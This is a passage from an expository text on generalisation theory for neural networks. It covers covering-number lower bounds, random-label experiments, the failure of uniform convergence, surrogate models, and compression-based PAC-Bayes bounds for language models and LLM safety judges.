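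ReLU networks have a second kind of duplicate, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. We could therefore fix the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, but this removes only one parameter per unit, or 1,000 out of the million.

### A lower bound for any cover

Networks may have other, less obvious duplicates. Ou and Bölcskei deal with all of them at once by measuring the distance between the functions that networks compute, not between their parameters. For ReLU networks whose width w and depth D are at least 60, whose weights and biases are at most B in absolute value (with B ≥ 1), and for r below 1/2, they prove that

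log N(r) ≥ c · w²D · log((w + 1)ᴰ · Bᴰ / r)

where c is a positive constant. Rounding every weight gives an upper bound of the same form, with 30 in place of c. No rearrangement of the grid can therefore make the metric entropy of these functions grow more slowly with width or depth.

The proof uses a large packing, which forces any cover to be large. We only need to consider networks with a single input between 0 and 1, because a network with more inputs can ignore the others. We divide the interval into m equal pieces and consider continuous functions that are linear on each piece. The heights at the breakpoints determine each function, and we allow only heights that are multiples of 4rm, up to some maximum E. Any two distinct functions differ by at least 4rm at some breakpoint, so their average distance over the interval is more than r. We can choose the heights independently, so the packing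 has at least (E/(4rm))ᵐ functions.

The remaining steps show that networks can compute these functions with a large m and a very large E. About half of the layers produce a function whose number of pieces is proportional to w²D. Each of the other layers multiplies the heights by up to about wB/2. The logarithm of the number of available heights is therefore of order D·log(wB) + log(1/r), and multiplying this logarithm by the number of pieces gives the lower bound.

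The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. A network with 60 layers of width 1,000 has about 60 million weights, but the construction uses it to produce only 2,500 pieces, so the bounds differ by a factor of at least 720,000. Ou and Bölcskei chose their constants for convenience and note that they could be improved. The theorem determines how the entropy grows, but a particular network could still have a much smaller cover.

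The theorem also covers only one set of functions and one distance. Its only restriction on the weights is a separate limit on each one, which permits the amplifying layers. The distance is an average over the whole cube of possible inputs, and real images occupy a tiny part of that cube, so two networks that are far apart may agree on every realistic image. The packing distinguishes functions by the size of their outputs, and most of these differences would not affect a capped loss. For predicted labels, the VC-dimension lower bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues shows similar growth, but their construction puts no limit on the weights.

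### Networks that fit random labels

There is more direct evidence that large networks have no small cover. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing the training settings. The table shows the results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

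| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

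The Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random labels, where guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. A uniform bound that holds for every distribution must also hold for random labels, so at this sample size it can't be below about 0.90 for any set that contains both networks. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network similarly fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

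Suppose a set of networks can fit every possible labelling of the 50,000 images with full margin. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings, and networks that fit different ones have losses that differ by 1 for some image and label, so a cover at any radius below 1/2 needs at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions. The logarithm of this number is about 115,000, which makes the finite-class bound on the gap at least 1.07. A better cover could not help, because every cover at such a radius needs at least this many functions.

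The experiments tested only a few labellings, but Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k parameters can produce any outputs on n distinct examples with k inputs. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 parameters. All n hidden units can share one weight vector, chosen so that it gives every image a different score. We sort the images by score and set the threshold of unit j so that the unit outputs zero on the first j − 1 images and a positive value on image j. We can then choose the output weights in order, since the weight of unit j adjusts the network's output on image j without affecting earlier images.

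This construction may need very large weights, so a limit on the weights could in principle exclude networks that fit random labels. Weight decay did not reliably exclude them. The Inception network and the fully connected networks trained with it still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly, although AlexNet failed to.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the random labels also count against the idea that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the full set of networks. If training could reach only a simple set of models, the generalisation gap would be small for any labels. Random labels force the test error to be high, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero. The set that training reaches must therefore depend on the data, or at least on the distribution they come from.

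### A classifier that fails on mirrored data

Nagarajan and Kolter take this restriction as far as it can go. They fix a distribution and a training procedure and keep only the models that the procedure returns. They also allow a fraction δ of unlucky samples to be discarded, along with the models trained on them. In their examples, every remaining model has a small population loss, yet any two-sided uniform bound, meaning a bound on the absolute value of the gap, is at least nearly 1.

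Their simplest example is a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a signal coordinate equal to 2y/√n and many noise coordinates, which are independent normal variables with mean zero and total variance 32. (The original version allows several signal coordinates.) The parameters start at zero, and one gradient step makes the parameter vector equal to the sum of y·x over the training examples.

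Take 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. A prediction is correct if y·f(x), the score multiplied by the label, is positive. The signal contributes 4 to this number on every example, while the contribution of the noise depends on whether the classifier has seen it before:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | y·f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
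| Training | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training, with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The noise in a fresh example is nearly perpendicular to all the training noise, so it hardly affects the score, and the error rate is about 0.004%. But the parameter vector contains the noise of each training example, which adds that noise's squared length, about 32, to the example's score. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and the label, the classifier gets all 1,000 of the changed examples wrong.

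The noise distribution is symmetric, so the mirrored sample is just as likely as the original. A uniform convergence guarantee with δ = 1/4 holds on a collection of samples with total probability at least 3/4. A random sample lies outside this collection with probability at most 1/4, and so does its mirror image, so both lie inside with probability at least 1/2. When both do, the guarantee must cover the classifier trained on the original sample and evaluated on the mirrored one. Its empirical loss on the mirrored sample is 1 and its population loss is almost 0, so the bound must be almost 1, which is too large to be useful.

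In general, if the actual gap is at most ε, the best two-sided uniform bound is at least 1 − ε. The theorem applies when δ is at most 1/4 and the number of noise coordinates is at least of order n·log(n/δ) and n·log(1/ε). Norm-based bounds fail in the same way. With a margin of 30, which every training example exceeds, the expression Rb/(γ√n) for linear models is about 1.1 whatever n is, because the length of the parameter vector grows like √n.

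The theorem also limits how small a cover can be. Suppose M functions cover, at radius 0.1, the ramp losses (with margin 1) of all the classifiers this procedure can return. The covering argument then gives a two-sided bound of 0.2 + √((log M + log 8)/(2n)) for δ = 1/4. No such bound can be below about 0.998, so log M must be at least about 1,270 for n = 1,000. Every cover of these classifiers is therefore too large to be useful, even though nearly all of the classifiers are almost perfect.

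Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network trained in the usual way. The inputs had 1,000 coordinates, and the two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units learned to separate them, and its test error fell like 1/√n as n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. For the mirrored sample, they moved every training point to the nearest point of the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this sample, even at the largest values of n. They showed this failure by experiment because they could not calculate the trained weights exactly, but the rest of the argument is the same.

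### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about particular distributions and training procedures. Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that networks trained on photographs or text behave the same way, and they state that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, limits the claim to "some example overparameterized settings".

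Later papers often state the result more broadly. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) describes it as a strong argument that any method based on uniform convergence is unlikely to explain generalisation. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) summarises it as an argument that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) goes further, stating that it proves every uniform bound over a fixed set to be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. This explanation mixes up two results. Memorisation is the problem in the random-label experiment, but the linear example has no label noise and every classifier in the set is accurate. Neither result applies to every fixed set, since a set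 of a thousand models has a useful bound at modest sample sizes.

A user needs only a one-sided bound, which guarantees that the population loss is not much higher than the empirical loss. On the mirrored sample, the empirical loss is instead far above the population loss. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) calls this "not a particularly concerning failure mode" and notes that the strategy used against two-sided bounds cannot rule out one-sided ones. If every model in the set has a population loss of at most ε, then none can have a population loss more than ε above its empirical loss.

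That observation assumes the low population loss that a guarantee is supposed to establish, so it does not provide a method of proof. A one-sided version of the covering argument still needs a union bound over the same grid, and with log M at 1,270 or more it still gives a bound of about 1. Nagarajan and Kolter show that their result also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average loss of a randomly chosen model, even though researchers usually state these bounds as one-sided.

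Some researchers study the training procedure instead. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue from stability, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model. They expect networks to be stable when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, as they do when the examples share a pattern. But studying the procedure does not guarantee a small gap either. Burla and Livni prove that, for a worst-case convex problem, the gap after T steps of gradient descent with step size η can be of order √(ηT/n^1.5). With n = 10,000 examples and ηT = 10,000, this is 0.1 before constants, and it grows with further training.

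### Replacing the trained model with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if we apply it to a different model. Let θ̂ be the trained model and Q a surrogate for it, which may be a random choice among several models. Then

L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂) = [L(θ̂) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + [L̂(Q) − L̂(θ̂)]

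The proof of the covering theorem uses the same three brackets, with the nearest grid point as Q, and shows that the first and last are small for every model in the set. Here they need to be small only on average, for the model that training returns, and uniform convergence needs to hold only for the possible surrogates.

An obvious surrogate in the linear example is the classifier with all its noise parameters set to zero. Its gap is tiny, but all the difficulty is then in bounding the first bracket, because we still have to show that the noise parameters don't increase the error on fresh data. Negrea and colleagues avoid this by choosing a surrogate for which the first bracket is zero on average.

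They demonstrate the method on strings of bits. Suppose that the strings have 40 bits, that all strings are equally likely, and that the label is 1 if at most half of the bits are 1. The learner mislabels a string if the string is not in the training set but its complement (the string with every bit flipped) is. It labels all other strings correctly. With 1,000 training examples, it mislabels at most 1,000 of the roughly 10¹² strings, so its error rate is below one in a billion. But if every string in the training set is replaced by its complement, the learner almost certainly mislabels the entire new sample. That sample is as likely as the original, so two-sided uniform convergence fails again.

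The surrogate averages the classifiers that the learner would return if the first 20 bits of each training string were redrawn at random and the last 20 were kept. A redrawn sample has the same distribution as an original one, so the surrogate has the same average population loss as the learner. A redrawn training string is the complement of any given string with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With 1,000 training strings, the surrogate's loss is therefore at most about 0.001 on every input, and so is its gap on any sample, including the complemented one. The general theorem of Negrea and colleagues then bounds the original learner's expected gap by 0.007.

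This shows that uniform convergence can still be useful even when it fails for the trained model. It is a less complete explanation of real networks. Constructing the surrogate requires knowing the distribution from which to redraw the bits, and in this example that knowledge gives the error rate directly. Nobody has a comparable surrogate for a network trained on photographs.

Negrea and colleagues apply the idea to linear regression with noisy labels and more parameters than examples. Their surrogate is the model that the same procedure would return if the labels had no noise. They corrected an error in their original conditions, and the corrected theorem essentially matches an earlier result that Bartlett, Long and colleagues stated without mentioning uniform convergence. The distance between the trained model and its surrogate does not shrink to zero, since the surrogate's training loss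 approaches the variance of the noise while the trained model's is zero. An ordinary cover with a shrinking radius therefore could not replace the surrogate.

### Uniform convergence among models that fit the data

In linear regression with more parameters than examples, many parameter vectors, called interpolators, fit the training data exactly. Even if the labels are noisy, the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm can have a population loss close to the best possible. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

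Suppose one input coordinate has variance 1 and carries all the information about the label. The other coordinates are junk; they far outnumber the examples and have a total variance of 100. The label noise has variance 0.5, so the lowest possible squared error is 0.5, and always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. With 10,000 examples, the smallest interpolator has a squared length of about 50, because it uses many small parameters on the junk coordinates to reproduce the noise.

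Even one-sided uniform convergence fails for a ball of this size, because the ball contains models whose population loss is far above their training loss. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, confirming a conjecture from *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. In a direction that mixes the signal with the junk, the variance of the inputs is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1 larger in the population than in the sample. A parameter vector with a squared length of 50 in that direction therefore has a population loss about 5 higher than its training loss. This gap grows without limit as n grows with the total junk variance fixed, so considering only one-sided gaps does not make norm-ball bounds work in general.

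The model responsible for this gap also has a large training loss, so nobody would choose it. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, exclude such models by requiring uniform convergence only for interpolators. The finite-class bound for models with zero training loss, which falls like 1/n, relies on the same restriction. If the inputs are normally distributed with an average squared length of b², they prove that every interpolator of length at most R satisfies

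L(θ) ≤ (1 + a small correction) · R²b²/n

A more precise version counts only the variance of the junk coordinates. In the example, it gives a bound of about 0.61 with 10,000 examples and 0.51 with a million, ignoring corrections that tend to zero as the numbers of examples and junk coordinates grow. It also applies to interpolators whose norm is above the minimum. If the norm is 10% above the minimum, the bound is 21% higher. This supports the view that these models generalise because their norm is small, and not because of some other property of the minimum-norm interpolator.

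The factor in front has to approach 1 for this to work. Earlier results for general distributions gave almost the same expression, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. Even a constant of 2 would leave a bound of 1.0 however much data there was, which is no better than always predicting zero. The covering arguments described so far lose much larger constants. Koehler and colleagues use a comparison theorem for normal variables instead of a cover. Their result is limited to linear regression with normally distributed inputs, although they see no reason why a similar bound should not hold much more widely.

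For neural networks, the question remains open. Ebtekar and colleagues write that, despite much investigation, it is still unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks do not overfit. Work on uniform bounds continues. For example, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the Rademacher complexity of shallow networks from above and below.

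Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that a large trained network, like their linear classifier, is the sum of two parts. One part is simple and determines nearly all predictions on new data. The other consists of small fluctuations specific to the training examples, which rarely affect new predictions but make uniform convergence fail. They suggest that compressing or randomly perturbing a network may suppress these fluctuations, which would explain why the bounds for such networks are stronger.

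## Grids made of compressed models

A covering grid has to work for every parameter setting in the ball, including the most sensitive networks, so its points must lie very close together. Most users need a guarantee for only one model. If they round or otherwise compress the trained network and use the compressed version, that version is itself a grid point. The bound then doesn't need the term 2Kr for the distance to the grid, and the grid can be made coarser as long as the training loss stays acceptable. Such grids give informative bounds even for language models with billions of parameters.

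### Charging each model for its description

A code is a rule, fixed before anyone sees the data, that maps bit strings to models. No valid string may be a prefix of another, so a decoder can tell where a description ends. An ordinary file can be made to meet this condition by putting its length at the front, which takes few extra bits. Let m be the number of bits in the description of θ.

The union bound for a finite list gives each of the M models the same share of the failure probability, δ/M. Here we give a model θ with an m-bit description the share δ·2⁻ᵐ, so models with shorter descriptions get larger shares. These shares add up to at most δ. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin forever and write down the results as bits. The sequence begins with the description of θ with probability 2⁻ᵐ. It cannot begin with two different descriptions, because no description is the beginning of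 another. The probabilities 2⁻ᵐ therefore add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality.

Hoeffding's inequality in one direction gives a probability of at most exp(−2nt²) that L(θ) exceeds L̂(θ) by more than t. Setting this equal to δ·2⁻ᵐ and solving for t proves the description-length bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that the code can describe satisfies

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √( (m·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

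If all M models have descriptions of the same length, log₂ M bits, this is the finite-class bound again. Wu (2025), in *Generalization via Uniform Concentration*, applies that bound to a model that stores every parameter in a fixed number of bits, and concludes that it gives a guarantee only when the model has few parameters compared with the number of examples. The weighted version can give a tighter guarantee if the trained model has a much shorter description than most models of its size.

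The proof uses no Lipschitz constant and no bound on the weights, and it works for the zero-one loss. For a five-layer network, the worst-case Lipschitz constant required 59 binary places per weight. With this proof, we can instead try four bits, or two, and measure the rounded network's training loss L̂(θ), which reflects any damage from rounding.

The decoder must not depend on the data, just like the grid in the covering theorem. Otherwise, the trained network could be built into the decoder and encoded in one bit, and the bound would fail.

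A gap of ε allows about 2.9·ε² bits per example. With MNIST's 60,000 images and a gap of 0.1, the whole model must fit into about 1,700 bits.

A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality helps when the training loss is small or the bound is near 1. It leads to

L̂·log(L̂/L) + (1 − L̂)·log((1 − L̂)/(1 − L)) ≤ (m·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n

whenever L is above L̂. If the training loss is zero, this becomes L ≤ 1 − exp(−(m·log 2 + log(1/δ))/n). The result is always below 1, so the natural test of whether it is informative is whether it beats random guessing.

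For random labels, this form of the bound gives the correct error rate. CIFAR-10's training images have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so a network that fits a random one almost always needs a description of at least about 166,000 bits. At that length the bound is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90, the error rate of guessing. A bound that applies the same complexity penalty to every model must be as large for the network trained on true labels, but the description-length bound can be much smaller if that network compresses well.

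### Spreading the guarantee over many models

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this argument. They start from a prior P, a probability distribution over models fixed before seeing the data, and bound the average loss of models drawn from another distribution Q, which may depend on the data. The version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use is

average L ≤ average L̂ + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

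where KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q(θ)/P(θ)) over models drawn from Q. A code defines a prior that gives each model a probability of at least 2⁻ᵐ. If Q puts all its weight on one model, KL(Q‖P) is at most m·log 2, and we recover the description-length bound apart from a small logarithm.

A more spread-out Q can have a smaller KL term. Suppose a code stores a weight in 8 bits, and the last 3 bits make no difference to the loss. If Q is uniform over those 3 bits, the weight adds 5·log 2 to the KL term instead of 8·log 2. PAC-Bayes bounds can therefore be tighter for a network whose loss barely changes when its weights change slightly.

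If several descriptions give exactly the same behaviour, no random choice among them is necessary. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, add up the prior probabilities of all implementations with identical losses and calculate the description length from the total. If three implementations are equally likely and two behave identically, their shared behaviour takes 0.58 bits to describe instead of 1.58. In one test on a four-layer language model, this lowered the bound from 0.633 to 0.602 bits per prediction. Coarser rounding makes more implementations behave identically, but the reduction was still modest in these tests.

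### The first informative bounds for networks

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues connected compression to generalisation in 2018, in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. They measured how well a network's layers suppress noise and used this to prove that some simpler network performs almost as well. The resulting bounds were vacuous even on MNIST. A year earlier, Dziugaite and Roy had obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound on MNIST, but they had to retrain the network to minimise the bound.

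Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, instead applied ordinary compression software to trained networks. On MNIST, they took LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, removed all but 1.5% of the weights and stored each remaining one as a 4-bit index into a short list of values. The compressed network took up 8.1 KiB. Adding random noise to the weights hardly affected its accuracy, and accounting for this in the PAC-Bayes bound reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB. The resulting bound on the error rate was 46%.

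For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they compressed a MobileNet from 5.93 MiB to an effective 350 KiB. Its error rate was 35% on the training images, and the bound on its error rate for new images was 96.5%, slightly below the 99.9% expected from random guessing. Getting below random guessing required the sharper form, since the square-root formula would have given more than 120%.

Zhou and colleagues also compressed networks that had memorised CIFAR-10 images with varying fractions of random labels. Removing half the weights had almost no effect on any network's training accuracy. Under heavier pruning, accuracy fell faster for networks trained on a larger fraction of random labels, as the counting argument predicts.

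In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues then looked for shorter descriptions by restricting training. They set the network's weights to a random starting point plus a fixed random matrix times a short vector, and trained only the vector. The decoder can regenerate the starting point and the matrix from a random seed, so the code has to store only the vector. They concluded that networks trained on structured data are far more compressible than anyone had shown, and that this compressibility alone explains many aspects of how the networks generalise.

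### Four bits per parameter, twenty tokens per parameter

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. For a given amount of computation, the lowest loss comes from training on about 20 tokens per parameter. If such a model keeps most of its accuracy with 4 bits per parameter, its description takes 4/20 = 0.2 bits per token. Counting every token as an example and ignoring the tiny term log(1/δ), the bound on the gap is

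√(0.2 · log 2 / 2) ≈ 0.26

for a loss between 0 and 1, such as the zero-one loss of the model's top guess. The size of the model cancels out. By comparison, a cover with the 41.6 per parameter of the five-layer example would give 1.02 at the same ratio, before adding the term 2Kr. The next table gives the gap for other cases.

| Bits per parameter | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 tokens per parameter |
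|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The usual loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, which has no upper limit because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi and co-workers bound the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss then varies by at most 13.0 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and the mixing adds at most 0.1. The gap between training loss and loss on new text is guaranteed to be at most about 3.5 nats. This is loose, since a good model has a training loss of about 2 nats, but it still limits the loss on new text to about 5.5 nats, compared with 10.8 for random guessing.

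### Tokens that depend on one another

Neighbouring tokens are far from independent. As with frames from video clips, one solution is to treat each document, or each long chunk of text, as a single example, but this leaves far fewer examples. The 9 billion tokens of the OpenWebText dataset make about 9 million chunks of 1,024 tokens, or about one chunk for every 14 parameters of the smallest GPT-2 model.

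*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the tokens as examples and replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's. For a fixed model, let Dᵢ be its expected loss on the i-th token given the preceding text, minus its actual loss on that token. Whatever the preceding text is, Dᵢ has mean zero. Hoeffding's proof uses independence to split the average of exp(s·(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) into n factors, each at most exp(s²/8). Without independence, we can start with the last token. Given all the earlier text, the average of exp(s·Dₙ) is at most exp(s²/8), so we can replace that factor with its bound and move to the token before. After n steps we have the same bound as for independent examples, and the weighted union bound works as before.

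The drawback is that the theorem now bounds the average loss on the contexts in the training text when only the next token of each is redrawn, instead of the loss on new documents. If every context determined its next token, redrawing would change nothing and the bound would hold trivially, even for a model that had memorised the text. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, especially at the start of a sentence. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes by letting a larger model redraw the tokens. The estimates had a correlation of 97.9% in magnitude with the models' average accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but among a few models from one family, almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

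### Bounds for working language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models, counting chunks of text as samples. These bounds required compressing GPT-2 so much that it produced ungrammatical text. For the original GPT-2, the same method gave a bound of 65.37 bits per token, which is worse than the 15.62 bits for random guessing. When tokens are counted instead of chunks, much milder compression is enough. The table compares the results. The LLaMA2 models in it were rounded to 2 bits per parameter and evaluated on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

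| Model | Examples | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing | Bound on top-guess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, heavily compressed | Chunks | 12.09 | 15.62 | 96.2% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | Tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

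Beating random guessing is a low standard, since word frequencies alone are enough. Lotfi and colleagues computed token-level bounds of 11.3 bits for a table of word frequencies and 10.5 bits for a table of which word follows which. Longer contexts made the tables too big to improve the bound. The 7.61 bits for GPT-2 therefore reflect more than simple statistics of neighbouring words.

Within each family, the larger model has the worse bound, although larger models predict text better. The bound is worse because the description grows in proportion to the number of parameters while the dataset stays the same. At 2 bits per parameter, the description-length formula adds about 6 percentage points to the bound on top-guess error for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 20 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

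Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, compare models that each have 20 tokens per parameter. They also replace Azuma's inequality with one that uses the measured variation of the loss, as relative-deviation bounds do for independent data. Let c = m·log 2/n be the description length per token in nats, and V the size of the vocabulary. The gap is then at most

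c·log V + √(2c) + Σ·√c + (the loss that rounding adds)

plus a negligible term for the failure probability. Σ measures how far the loss on each token deviates from what the model itself expects, and √(2c) pays for mixing in random guesses. With 3 bits per parameter, they estimate the total at 1.8 nats, while the square-root formula gives about 3.

They tested this on the Pythia models, a public family with published training data, at 4 bits per parameter. The bound improved as the models grew because the training loss, Σ and the rounding error all fell. But the two largest terms, c·log V and √(2c), stay constant at a fixed number of bits per parameter, so this method cannot prove that the gap vanishes with model size.

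A code that stores a model's parameters needs bits for every one of them, however little the model has learned. Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in a model from its training curve and found that this information grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Their estimate was not a complete code for the model, so it could suggest a trend but not prove a bound.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, published such a code in July 2026. It stores a recipe for repeating the training of a student model:

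1. The student generates many candidate training batches, using a random seed that the decoder also has.
2. A teacher model, trained on real data, picks one batch in such a way that the choice has the same distribution as the teacher's own output.
3. The code records only the number of the chosen batch, and the student trains on it.

The decoder can regenerate the chosen batches and repeat every training step without the teacher. Recording each choice takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, so the code grows only where the teacher still differs from the student. If they match completely, any batch will do and the record takes almost no bits.

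For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, these codes take roughly 1 bit per parameter. With Σ at 0.27, the level it approached in the Pythia models, going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 lowers the first three terms of the bound from 2.1 nats to 0.7. The new bound is lower than the one for a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. The number of bits per parameter falls as models grow, and if this trend continues, the guaranteed gap goes to zero.

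The bound also changes in the right direction in cases where earlier bounds did not. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, larger models had smaller bounds and smaller test losses. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass, then rose as the model began to memorise. A code that stores parameters at fixed precision has the same length however many passes the model makes.

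Producing the code would often be impractical because the time to find a suitable batch grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to encode the batch. Qiu and colleagues therefore simulate the process and calculate how long the code would be.

### Judges with eighty-bit adaptations

The decoder may contain anything that does not depend on the n examples, including an entire pretrained model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026), Lamb, Torr and Rudner apply this to models that classify other models' responses as safe or unsafe. They adapt existing judges with up to 8 billion parameters to new safety data, and only the adaptation counts toward the complexity term in the bound.

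The most compact of these methods can train as few as one number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, storing each number in 2 bits takes 64 bits, and a scale shared by all layers takes another 16. Stating the length of this 80-bit description adds 11 bits. Standard low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and its bounds were vacuous in every test.

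On that dataset, BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 examples, the guaranteed upper bounds on the compact judges' error rates ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. An 80-bit description adds only about one percentage point to the bound, so most of the bound comes from errors the judge makes on the sample. The compact judges' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA versions.

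The smallest dataset had 792 examples, for which the square-root formula gives the same description a penalty of about 20 percentage points. Setting aside 158 of them as a test set would give a penalty of about 10 points, whatever the size of the adaptation. Lamb and colleagues argue that labelled safety data are too scarce to set aside and that a test set cannot show why a judge generalises. The second reason seems stronger, at least at this sample size. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive a bound from the number of internal features a language model uses. They likewise concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to their frozen model would give a tighter bound.

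### The compressed model and the original

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that these guarantees apply to the compressed model but do not control how it relates to the original. The objection matters for GPT-2, whose heavily compressed version wrote much worse text, and for requential coding, which encodes the student but not the teacher. It does not matter when people use the compressed model itself, as they do with rounded language models and could with the compact judges.

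Bazinet and colleagues proposed a way to transfer the guarantee in February 2026. Let f be the original classifier and h the compressed one. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

error rate of f ≤ error rate of h + probability that f and h disagree

The description-length bound limits the error rate of the compressed model h. Checking whether h disagrees with the original model needs no labels, so we can measure how often they disagree on fresh unlabelled data and bound the probability of disagreement as we would bound the error rate of a single fixed model. The covering proof also replaces a model with a nearby grid point, but it bounds the difference between them using a worst-case Lipschitz constant instead of measuring it.

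| | Test error of h | Bound for h | Test error of f | Bound for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |

On CIFAR-10 the bound is six times the true error rate, because every image that f gets right and h gets wrong counts as a disagreement. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the compressed network on half of the CIFAR-10 training set and treated the result as part of the decoder. The codes take up only about 0.03 kilobytes because they describe just a small further adjustment, which hardly improved the network. If the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement had labels, testing f on them directly would give a bound of about 7.5%, so the method is useful mainly when labels are expensive.

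Than and Phan instead divide the space of inputs into regions and bound the error of the unmodified network. For a large vision model with an error rate of 20% on ImageNet's validation images, they report a bound of 30%. However, the penalty in their computable bound depends on how many examples fall into each region and not on the network, so the bound cannot hold for every network trained on those examples. The same penalty would apply to the Inception network that fitted 95% of random labels on ImageNet, which has a gap of about 0.95 between its training and test error. The bound does hold for a network that was not trained on the examples, but Hoeffding's inequality already covers that case.

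Than and Phan also point out that compression bounds need a finite set of models. Rounding makes the set finite, and the weighted union bound works even for an infinite list of descriptions. The practical difficulty is the length of the description, since the gap is 0.74 with 32 bits per parameter and 0.26 with 4 bits.

### Average loss and behaviour elsewhere

A bound on next-token loss applies to text like the training text. The chat versions of LLaMA2 have looser bounds than the originals because training for dialogue made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not cover the quality of what a model writes, which may matter more than its loss on natural text. An average can also hide rare failures. If a model behaves badly in one context out of a million, its average zero-one loss rises by at most one millionth, far less than the gap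 of 0.26 allowed by the guarantee in the example above.

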